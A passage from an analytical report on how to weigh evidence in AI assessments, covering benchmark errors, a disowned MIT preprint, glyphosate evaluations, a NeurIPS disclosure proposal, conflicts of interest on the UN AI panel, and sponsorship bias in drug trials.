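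METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans need to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to follow a flexible curve instead, and compared how well different methods predicted results left out of the fitting. Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not challenge the finding of exponential growth.

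This reanalysis tested METR's statistics more thoroughly than a referee usually could, but it depended on METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian could not inspect private tasks to see whether their scoring programs worked. They also had to use METR's task lengths, although METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

METR's margins of error are often a factor of two in each direction, far more than the 20 per cent correction. Leaving out the public tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 per cent, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, with no mistake involved. One of the study's main authors warned in a January note for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. An assessor can reasonably treat the conference paper as support for the method and the long trend. For a particular model's horizon, the assessor should give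 the estimate's date, version and margin of error.

### Errors inside benchmarks

Kwa and colleagues also checked their trend on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model proposes a repair, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after software developers screened the problems for unfair tests.

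OpenAI later audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, deliberately choosing ones that models often failed. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that OpenAI found faulty tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. The true share of the full benchmark could be higher, since the other problems may also have faults. But the 59.4 per cent figure can't be applied to all 500, because faulty tests were more likely among the problems OpenAI chose.

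OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests can lower a model's score by rejecting correct answers, while earlier exposure to the problems can raise it. A referee who saw only the final score could not tell how far these effects cancelled out. OpenAI sells models that customers compare on such benchmarks, so it has an interest in which benchmarks they trust. But it was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create, and outsiders can inspect the problems.

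Outsiders cannot easily check FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because Epoch AI keeps most of them private so that models cannot learn the answers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports results on a corrected set, after Epoch addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. That figure does not show how much any model's score was wrong. Outside readers depended on Epoch to find and disclose the errors.

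Referees usually take an established benchmark as given and focus on how the paper uses it. Checking hundreds of its answers would take far longer than reading the paper. If several reviewed papers use the same faulty benchmark, they can all repeat its errors, even though the referees did their job competently. An assessor should therefore look for an audit of the benchmark as well as a review of the paper.

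### The preprint that MIT disowned

A referee is unlikely to find a fault in data that only the author has seen. In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment at a large, unnamed company that had given an AI tool to 1,018 scientists. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Leading economists praised the work, and newspapers reported it.

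MIT began a confidential review after someone with experience in materials science raised doubts. In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server to withdraw the paper and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* to stop considering it. MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy, so readers cannot examine its reasons.

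The journal had not accepted the paper, so journal review had not failed. The case shows that a preprint's reputation is weak evidence that its data are sound. Experienced economists could judge the design and the statistics but could not confirm that the experiment had taken place as described. Contacting the company or inspecting the original records would have been the useful check. An assessor faces the same difficulty when an AI company reports an internal trial but keeps the records private, although a known company with a legal address has more to lose from inventing a trial.

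### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Assessors who use unpublished company studies can reach different conclusions from those who use only public literature, as happened with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". IARC bars its experts from using studies that the public cannot obtain. In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had also used unpublished studies from manufacturers, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

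In a 2019 article in *Environmental Sciences Europe*, agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the evidence used by IARC with that used by the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had reached much the same conclusion as EFSA. He counted tests for genotoxicity, or damage to genetic material that can lead to cancer.

| Tests that the EPA cited | Number of tests | Number showing damage |
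|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate, company studies | 52 | 1 |
| Pure glyphosate, published studies | 52 | 35 |
| Commercial weedkillers, company studies | 43 | 0 |
| Commercial weedkillers, published studies | 65 | 49 |

IARC used 118 tests in its main tables, 83 of which showed damage. Benbrook concluded that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies and IARC mostly on peer-reviewed ones. He also argued that IARC gave more weight to commercial products and to people exposed at work.

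Benbrook had an interest of his own, which he disclosed in the article. He had served as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate and cancer. His count is still useful because others can compare it with the agencies' published lists, but his explanation of the gap deserves more caution.

EFSA had already given a different explanation. It had assessed the active ingredient, while IARC had also considered commercial mixtures, whose other ingredients might cause the damage. EFSA added that it had seen more studies than IARC, including detailed reports from tests following international laboratory standards. The EPA similarly said it had used 15 animal cancer studies, while IARC had used eight.

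The difference between pure glyphosate and commercial mixtures cannot explain the whole gap, since the results of company and published studies also differed sharply for pure glyphosate. Laboratories may have used different kinds of test. Companies may have designed or reported studies in ways that favoured their product, and journals may have been more likely to publish positive results. Benbrook's count cannot show how much each of these contributed.

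Peer review did not settle the question either. Admitting only public, reviewed studies would have excluded much of the regulators' evidence, while trusting standardised company studies would have given weight to work that outsiders could not check. Medicine has had a related problem, as researchers who reanalysed drug trials using unpublished reports sometimes reached different conclusions. AI assessors could likewise reach opposite findings about a model depending on whether they accept its developer's private tests. They should publish how many results come from those tests and how many come from other sources, so readers can see how much the finding depends on that choice.

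### A stricter rule for safety claims at NeurIPS

In a May 2026 position paper, Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at the University of Oxford, propose that NeurIPS ask authors who make safety claims about advanced AI to release their evidence, show it to a confidential panel, or make a weaker claim.

The rule would cover papers arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough to release, is below a danger threshold, or has adequate safeguards. It would usually not cover a score reported without such a conclusion. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also include any paper that reports tests of help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks, self-replication or strategic deception, whatever the result, so that authors could not avoid the rule through careful wording.

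Authors would list each safety claim and the material needed to evaluate it. They would also say which version of the model they tested, in what setting, with which safeguards running, and what uncertainty remained. Each claim would then go into one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the authors provide | How strong the claim can be |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and enough detail to rerun the test | Full empirical support |
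| Controlled | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary | Strong but qualified support |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background only, with no power to justify a release |

In the first year, ordinary referees would check the lists. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would examine private material for at most five papers. In the third, papers would carry labels showing their tier. NeurIPS could ask for revisions, weaken a claim in its published assessment, or reject a paper whose authors had demanded confidentiality in bad faith.

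Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of the need. It gave the sector an average of 40 points out of 100. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. They also cite Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report and a risk assessment. The UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute also evaluated the model. Outsiders still could not reproduce the main safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

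These examples show that companies withhold a great deal, but not how many safety papers at NeurIPS would fail if someone repeated the tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't count such failures, but they do cite research showing that many comparisons of attacks on AI models are invalid because the researchers measured success in different ways. Repeating an invalid comparison would produce the same misleading number, so disclosure would help mainly by letting a specialist see what was wrong with the measurement.

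Companies have a serious security objection to publishing everything, because prompts that draw weapons advice from a model could help an attacker. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that medical ethics boards and reviewers of classified research already examine sensitive material in private. In their invented example, a review panel accepts a claim about weapons risk but reports that the automated judge disagreed with most human judges about 8 per cent of the time, and that nobody tested the model with tools for acting on its own. An ordinary referee without the private files might have missed the disagreement.

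A company may still refuse because a panel could leak trade secrets or dangerous details. The proposal's secure facilities, access logs and ban on local copies would reduce that risk but not remove it. Panel members would also have to step aside if they had recently taken money from the company or written a paper with its staff. That would protect their independence but leave fewer people to choose from in a small field. For material too dangerous even for the panel, the restricted tier is a sensible compromise because the authors can keep the material secret but cannot use it to persuade readers that a release is safe.

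A company could also avoid the process by publishing its claim in a system card. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of a NeurIPS paper. That may be true of new research methods, but it is much less convincing for release decisions, which companies already justify in their own reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues also estimate that the panel would need 40 to 60 hours for each paper, so it could not cover every new model. An assessment team could still adopt the easiest part of the proposal and ask for the list of claims and test conditions before it cites a system card.

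## Conflicts of interest: the people who assess and the sources they cite

The Oxford proposal for NeurIPS would have reviewers step aside if they had recently taken money from the company whose claims they were judging. People who write scientific assessments need a similar rule, because they decide which studies to use and how much confidence a finding deserves. The IPCC adopted one in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council's review. It applies to the people who write IPCC reports but not to those who produce or pay for the studies cited in them. For AI, those producers and funders include the companies whose products are being assessed.

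### Whom the IPCC policy covers

Governments adopted the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy in Abu Dhabi in May 2011. They added a disclosure form and procedures for using it in Kampala that November (IPCC, 2016). The task group that drafted the policy considered the rules that international organisations apply to salaried staff, but rejected them as unsuitable for volunteer scientists and a possible barrier to participation (IPCC, 2011). Most IPCC authors are volunteers with jobs elsewhere, so a rule against all outside interests would leave few people to write the reports.

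The IPCC (2024) applies its conflict-of-interest policy, last amended in Sofia in 2024, to its chair and vice-chairs, other members of its elected bureaus, lead authors of chapters, review editors, and the professional staff who support the working groups. Secretariat staff follow the ethics rules of the two UN bodies that employ them. The policy does not cover outside experts who comment on drafts, so an oil company's geologist could review a chapter without declaring anything, but would have to disclose the job before becoming a lead author.

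The IPCC defines a conflict of interest as a current professional, financial or other interest that could either significantly impair a person's objectivity in IPCC work or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. A potential conflict exists when the circumstances could lead "a reasonable person" to question the person's objectivity or suspect such an advantage. Authors must disclose potential conflicts, and others decide whether a real one exists. They do not judge the author's character or ability to stay objective, so an honest scientist can still have a conflict.

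The word "current" excludes interests that have ended or may never arise. It covers a pending job application, but not the possibility of applying one day. This limit would matter for AI, where researchers often move between companies, universities and government institutes. Someone who left an AI company last month would not have to declare their former salary, but any shares they kept would be a current interest.

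The IPCC also distinguishes a conflict of interest from a bias, by which it means a strongly held point of view. A conflict exists where someone "could secure a direct and material gain through outcomes in an IPCC product". A scientist who has argued for years that sea levels will rise quickly, but who gains nothing if the report agrees, has a bias in this sense rather than a conflict. The IPCC handles bias by choosing author teams with different perspectives and affiliations.

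This explanation is narrower than the definition, which includes professional interests and does not mention personal gain. The difference could determine whether some AI researchers count as having a conflict. For example, a university researcher might own no shares but work in a laboratory that runs its experiments on computing time donated by an AI company. The laboratory might lose that computing time if the researcher reports a harsh finding. This could impair the researcher's objectivity, which is what the definition requires, but the computing time is hard to call a direct gain from the wording of a report. The IPCC calls its policy "principles-based" and leaves such cases to judgment.

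### What authors declare, and who reads it

Before starting work, each author completes a form with yes-or-no questions and space for details. The author declares jobs and consulting work, research support, investments, patents and other intellectual property, expert testimony given for a company, and unpaid roles such as a seat on a charity's board. Broadly diversified funds that the author does not control are exempt. Other questions cover who pays for the author's travel and whether the results could harm the interests of close relatives or colleagues. According to the form, answering "yes" does not necessarily prevent anyone from taking part.

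The scientists elected to lead the relevant working group, known as its bureau, read the authors' forms and decide whether anyone has a conflict that cannot be resolved. A separate Conflict of Interest Committee checks candidates for the bureaus and takes difficult cases from the working groups. It consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two legal experts, one from each of the IPCC's parent organisations. The IPCC's leaders therefore judge one another to some extent, though committee members must withdraw from their own cases.

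When these bodies find a conflict, they first try to remove it, for example by having the person sell some shares or stay out of particular discussions. Candidates for a bureau are ineligible if the conflict remains. The committee can make an exception for an author who offers "a unique contribution", provided the committee can keep the conflict from harming the report. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for letting the author continue.

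The IPCC tells the public about an author's conflict only under that exception. It treats the forms and the records of its decisions as confidential, keeps them until five years after the assessment cycle ends, and then destroys them. Readers can find out how the procedure works but not whether a particular author owns shares in an energy company. The IPCC accepted less openness partly to keep volunteers willing to serve.

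### Why the same rule covers less in AI

If a company pays for a study and an author with no ties to the company cites it in a chapter, the author has nothing to declare, yet the company's interest has entered the assessment through the reference list. Under the IPCC's guidance on unreviewed literature, authors are supposed to find out who paid for the research, which partly fills this gap. But they don't have to name the funder beside the reference, and the conflict-of-interest committee never sees what they found.

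Climate scientists can tolerate this gap because companies control little of the basic evidence. Oceanographers with ships and funding could measure the Atlantic's circulation without an oil company's permission, and another team could check their results with its own instruments. If an oil company paid for a misleading paper on ocean currents, the IPCC's authors could compare it with work by people unconnected to the company. The gap is more serious in the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions, which draws more on company information.

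AI companies own the systems that assessors want to study. The private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford figures cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Developers decide who may test a model before release, how much those testers may see, and which internal results to publish. An assessment written entirely by professors with no company ties could still rely largely on company evidence, while a team that included company scientists could rely mainly on outside tests. Checking an assessment for conflicts of interest therefore means checking its authors and its sources separately.

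### The UN panel's members

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to do for AI roughly what the IPCC does for climate. Its 40 members published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General António Guterres had promised that the members would serve as private individuals, independent of any government, company or institution.

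At least two members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI worked at large AI companies when Guterres proposed them. Joëlle Barral led research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse was a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian aid and health, according to SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, a Slovak news report. The UN acknowledges this kind of background in its list of the panel's members, *Panel Members*, which includes the private sector among the fields they come from.

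Barral serves on the panel as a private individual and does not represent Google, but she still works there, which she would have to declare on the IPCC's form. Whether her job amounted to a conflict would depend partly on her task. An employee of Google DeepMind has much more at stake in a passage about the safety of leading AI models than in one about forecasting crop disease. The panel publishes its report in the name of all 40 members and does not say who wrote each chapter, so readers cannot see who worked on which passage.

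Assessors should also list interests outside industry on the form. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. The IPCC would ask him to disclose that position if it were relevant, as it would ask a climate scientist who sat on the board of an environmental group. Under the IPCC's distinction, his belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is a point of view, not a conflict of interest, and the remedy is to appoint other members with different views.

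### Donors, declarations and the panel's critics

Shortly after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the panel for asking the public to take its independence on trust. The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund that Tucker and colleagues describe as rooted in technology wealth. But they found no statement of the amounts, any conditions, or the split between money and in-kind support, and no declarations of the members' own interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture".

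Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, disclosed that one of them, Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. That gives her inside knowledge and perhaps a stake in how the panel turns out, but anyone can check whether the details are missing from the report.

The panel's members may have declared their interests privately, as IPCC authors do, but the IPCC has published its definition of a conflict, its blank declaration form and the composition of the committee that rules on conflicts. Tucker and colleagues found that neither the panel's report nor the documents on its organisation explain how it secures its independence. Readers therefore have neither the declarations nor a procedure they could trust.

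Part of the explanation is how governments set up the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not say how the panel would get its rules of procedure. The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. Tony Oweke, who wrote the article, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

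A plenary would bring a different risk, because governments also have interests in what an assessment concludes. IPCC governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues consider this the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem", but they could not tell whether states would filter the AI panel's reports similarly. They also want a firewall between the panel's scientific work and its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with its own policy goals. They want pooled contributions to replace national donations tied to particular work.

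On 25 September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times published Ahmed's investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). Ahmed reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie through a donor is less direct than a salary from an AI company. A foundation can fund a company and a scientist's institute without the scientist gaining anything from the company's success. Many such ties would not count as conflicts under the explanation that requires a "direct and material gain". The IPCC's definition is broader because it also covers an unfair advantage for "any person or organization", which a company could have even if no panel member made any money. If the IPCC's committee found that an IPCC author had a conflict that could not be resolved, it would have to remove the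 author or publish its reasons for an exception. The UN could now do the same for each conflict it has acknowledged. Itemised declarations, which Tucker and colleagues had requested in July, might have let readers find these ties without a journalist's help.

Other critics objected to the report's content. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the panel defines AI in a way that leaves out the people who develop it, although the panel writes elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, pointed out that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on private investment. Companies might well welcome both choices, but that does not show that anyone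 with a company tie made them. Salvaggio traced the definition to earlier wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union, and McNeil found the same enthusiasm for spreading AI in UN documents since 2019.

Tucker and colleagues raise a similar question about the panel's focus on the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, which matches the research agendas of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they object that the panel does not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the priorities reflect considered judgment or just who was on the panel. The panel would need to publish its method for setting priorities, because a declaration of interests would not explain it.

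### What the UN panel cites

The panel acknowledges that company evidence is weak. It writes that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own systems, that government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, and that confidence in safety therefore depends largely on "developer goodwill". Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, and that the panel does not say how it corrects for this.

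The reference list, which has at least 386 numbered entries, offers a partial check. The table sorts the first 100 by the publisher or venue printed in each entry. "Developer" means a company that builds general-purpose AI models. The preprint row includes working papers, and the last row includes reports from institutes and public bodies, news articles, books, and one entry without a venue. Repeated entries are counted each time they appear.

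| Type of source | First 100 entries | Entries 21–37, on measuring AI | Entries 81–100, on using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal and conference papers | 42 | 4 | 17 |
| Preprints and working papers | 23 | 10 | 2 |
| Developer documents | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Other grey literature and books | 29 | 3 | 1 |

Most of entries 21 to 37, which the panel introduces in its section on how people measure AI, are preprints. Entries 81 to 100 concern uses of AI in health, education, farming and work, and nearly all come from journals or conferences. The panel's overall share of reviewed papers does not show this difference. The evidence on measurement, where the panel says companies have the most control, has had the least formal review.

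Only six of the 100 entries are developer documents, and four of those concern safety frameworks. The panel cites them appropriately, to show that companies restrict model releases according to limits they set themselves.

The figure of six understates company influence, however, because the rule classifies sources by publisher and not by the authors' employers. Anthropic's Clio, a system for studying how people use its models, and GDPval, OpenAI's test of how well models do economically valuable work, both appear as preprints. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, come from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to developers. Scale AI falls in the last row because it is not mainly a developer of general-purpose models.

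The count also treats a passing reference and the sole support for a striking number as equal. Several claims in the report depend on company evidence more than the table suggests:

- The panel writes that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Its only reference is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about Google's cloud computing conference. One company's statement has become a figure for the whole industry.
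- It reports that an AI health assistant reached 93 per cent accuracy in deciding what care patients needed, against 85 per cent for a "comparable foreign solution". It names neither product. The reference is a magazine article about an assistant from SberHealth that runs on GigaChat, a Russian model, and the panel does not say who ran the comparison.
- In a box on hacking, it describes a 27-year-old flaw that a model found in the operating system OpenBSD. The nearest reference is Anthropic's announcement of its own security project.
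- In its summary, it states that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. A footnote much later says that OpenAI and other companies report their own user numbers and that nobody publishes a comparable total across platforms. Someone who uses two chatbots could appear in both companies' figures.

All four claims may be true. Google knows how its engineers write code, and other people can examine a repaired flaw in OpenBSD. But each claim makes AI look useful, capable or popular, and the company behind it benefits from that impression. A policymaker who reads only the sentence cannot tell that the claim came from an interested party.

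Tucker and colleagues are therefore right about a number of the panel's capability claims, but it would be unfair to apply their description to the whole report. One of their examples, the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, is also weak. It comes from a study by METR, which does not sell the models it tests, so the study isn't a company's assessment of itself.

Panel members also cite their own work. Seven of the first 100 entries in the reference list have at least one member as an author. Experts chosen for their knowledge of a field can hardly avoid this, and the IPCC does not treat it as a conflict unless the author stands to gain. Five of the 100 entries repeat a study or report listed under another number. METR's study, for instance, appears as both a web post and a conference paper. The length of the list therefore slightly overstates the amount of evidence.

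The panel does not attach IPCC-style confidence ratings to its findings. It lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on the wider economy and the danger that AI will help people make biological weapons. Elsewhere, readers have to infer the strength of the evidence from the wording. Tucker and colleagues recommend graded confidence language. To rate the claim about 75 per cent of new code, the panel would have had to check how many sources supported it, and would have found only one.

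### Industry reviewers and marked references

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites for its warning about company-designed tests. Company employees are among the UN panel members responsible for its text, whereas industry representatives commented on a draft of the 2026 safety report, along with representatives of civil society, government nominees and senior researchers.

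The IPCC's policy would not apply to these commenters, because it excludes reviewers. There is a good case for excluding them. A company engineer may notice that the authors have confused two versions of a model or misread the conditions of a test, and a valid correction is useful whoever makes it. The authors can also reject a bad comment from a reviewer more easily than one from a co-author with an equal say over the text.

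A reviewer can press for milder wording about a particular product, or a campaign group for harsher, and authors working to a deadline may accept a small change to avoid an argument. Readers could judge this influence if they could see the comments and the authors' answers. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback, and the same request makes sense for any assessment that invites companies to read its drafts.

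The safety report has also dealt with sources more directly than the IPCC does. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, put an asterisk beside each reference published by an AI company and each preprint with at least half of its authors working for AI companies. Readers could therefore see a conflicted source without looking up its authors. Under that rule, the UN panel would have marked at least eight of its first 100 references: the six developer documents, Clio and GDPval.

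The asterisk leaves some conflicts unmarked. The rule on authors applies only to preprints, so a company paper loses its mark once a journal publishes it, although peer review does not change who employs the authors. Studies by outside testers are also unmarked, even if the developer supplied the model, chose the conditions and approved the final text. And only readers who check the reference list will see the mark. Still, adding asterisks takes almost no work, and the UN panel could use them in its next annual report, due before governments meet again in May 2027.

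### How to use experts from companies

Defenders of including company members on assessment panels usually argue that nobody else knows enough. The UN panel writes that a handful of firms employ most of the engineering talent needed to build advanced AI, and that most governments in rich countries lack the technical staff to keep up. An author who has trained a large model may see at once that a test used poor prompts or that a claimed safeguard would be easy to remove. Academics are not a simple alternative, because many depend on companies for grants, computing time or access to models. Excluding everyone with ties to a company could leave a panel of people who had never worked with the systems they were assessing.

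This defence is strongest for general knowledge of how AI works. It is weaker for what assessors most lack, the unpublished results of safety tests. Employees normally owe their companies confidentiality, so one who sits on the panel can contribute technical skill but may be unable to mention that a test went badly.

Other scientific bodies let experts with outside interests serve, but differ in how much they disclose to the public. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes individual members' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, a standing committee reviews the forms in confidence. Tucker and colleagues recommend the EMA's approach for the UN panel because power in AI is so concentrated.

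Another reason to prefer the EMA as a model is that it assesses medicines that particular companies want to sell, so a favourable opinion can be worth a great deal to one firm. IPCC authors mostly write about the climate, emissions and whole industries, and seldom about whether one company's product works. AI assessments fall in between, because the UN panel approves no products but does discuss named companies and models. A few sentences about the safety of one model could influence customers, investors and regulators. Public forms would let readers check whether any author had shares in the company concerned.

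If panels published their members' interests, some experts would refuse to reveal their investments, and a searchable list would make it easy to attack a member for a trivial connection. The WHO's practice may be a workable compromise if the disclosures are specific and appear before the panel writes its conclusions. A panel could also publish the source and type of each interest without its exact value.

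After an expert discloses a conflict, someone still has to decide what that expert may do. Under the IPCC's procedures, one way to resolve a conflict is for the expert to withdraw from the relevant discussions. An AI panel could let company employees explain technical points, comment on drafts and write about subjects in which their employers have little at stake. Other members would decide how much confidence to place in findings about those companies' products.

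Employees would have to withdraw from more than the discussion of their own company's models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so a Google employee could gain from a harsh judgment on either of the other two. For a small group of rival developers like this, it would be sensible for employees to withdraw from all discussion of how safe and capable the group's leading models are. That would exclude them from some of the most important decisions, but academics and former employees with no remaining financial ties could still make those decisions.

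Even a panel that followed all these rules would have to use company evidence, so when a number comes from a developer, the authors should name the developer in the same sentence, including in the summary. "Google says that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code" is as short as the UN panel's version, and policymakers can see who made the claim.

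## Sponsorship bias and selective reporting

Sponsorship bias is the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to favour that party. One cause is selective reporting, which means publishing some tests or results and not others, depending on how they came out. A policymaker who reads "Google says" before a number knows that an interested party produced it, but not how far to adjust it or in which direction. The best measurements of this bias come from medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials and researchers can compare those trials with others.

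### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. They usually collect the trials in one area of medicine, sort them by declared funding source, and count how often each group favours the product. The best-known summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

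Lundh and colleagues give most results as risk ratios, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. If 60 per cent of other studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 per cent of industry-sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
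| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The figure for harms is based on four papers and is compatible with no difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for benefits and low for conclusions.

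Industry trials were no worse at assigning patients to groups or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives the drug), so sloppy methods do not explain the pattern. Lundh and colleagues concluded that industry studies have a bias that the standard checklists miss. A company can run a careful trial and still favor its own drug by comparing it with a weak alternative. Another, innocent explanation is that companies may pay for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. Because sponsors choose which trials to fund, these comparisons cannot fully separate the two explanations.

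AI developers also choose what to compare their models with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, in most of its safety results. Even if OpenAI ran every test perfectly, Astra could be safer than Sol and still not be safe enough.

Mixed funding seems to weaken sponsorship bias without removing it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92 per cent) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). Doctors may cite successful trials more often, so both shares are probably higher than in medicine as a whole. Trials with a full public protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as trials without one, so publishing the method apparently does little to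 change the results, though it lets readers see how a company designed its study.

The pattern also appears in nutrition research. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others.

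### Antidepressants and Tamiflu

To find out how many studies a company withheld, a researcher needs a list of all its studies, including the unpublished ones. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had such a list for antidepressants because companies had to tell the agency in advance about trials they planned to use in seeking approval, and to file the results whatever they were.

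*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, to what journals published. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, published 11 in a form that made the result look positive, and published only three in line with the FDA's judgment.

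A doctor who read only the journals would therefore have seen positive results in 94 per cent of the trials, when the true figure was 51 per cent. On average, the published effect of the drugs was 32 per cent larger than the effect in the FDA's files. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or journals had rejected them. The drugs still did better than placebo in the full data, so selective reporting had exaggerated a real benefit.

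Tamiflu, an influenza drug made by Roche, shows what the full record of a trial can add. In 2003 a pooled analysis of ten Roche trials reported that the drug reduced complications and hospital admissions, but journals had published only two of them in full. Cochrane reviewers led by Tom Jefferson asked for the rest, and Roche handed over its clinical study reports in 2013 after a long public campaign. A clinical study report is the company's own detailed account of a trial, which can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the planned analysis, and tables of outcomes and side effects.

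Using these reports, the Cochrane team concluded in 2014 that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from about 7 days to 6.3 and caused nausea and vomiting. The team found no good evidence that the drug kept adults out of hospital. A year later, a Roche-funded group using data on individual patients reported in *The Lancet* that the drug did reduce admissions. Access to the records did not settle the disagreement, but both sides could now cite the data behind their claims.

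In both cases the grey literature was the better source. Journals had reviewed the articles, but company reports and the files of a regulator that could demand and reanalyse the data contained more complete evidence. An assessor who accepted only journal articles would have overestimated both drugs.

A system card is not necessarily as good as a clinical study report. The company writes it for the public after seeing the results and decides which tests to include, so it is more like the journal article in these cases. The closest equivalent to a clinical study report would be the test plans, the full list of tests and the transcripts, which developers rarely release.

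### What a reported pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much selective reporting can matter. Suppose that a model is either safe or dangerous and that a reader starts with even odds. A safe model passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.3. If the developer runs the test once and would publish either result, a pass raises the probability that the model is safe to

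0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

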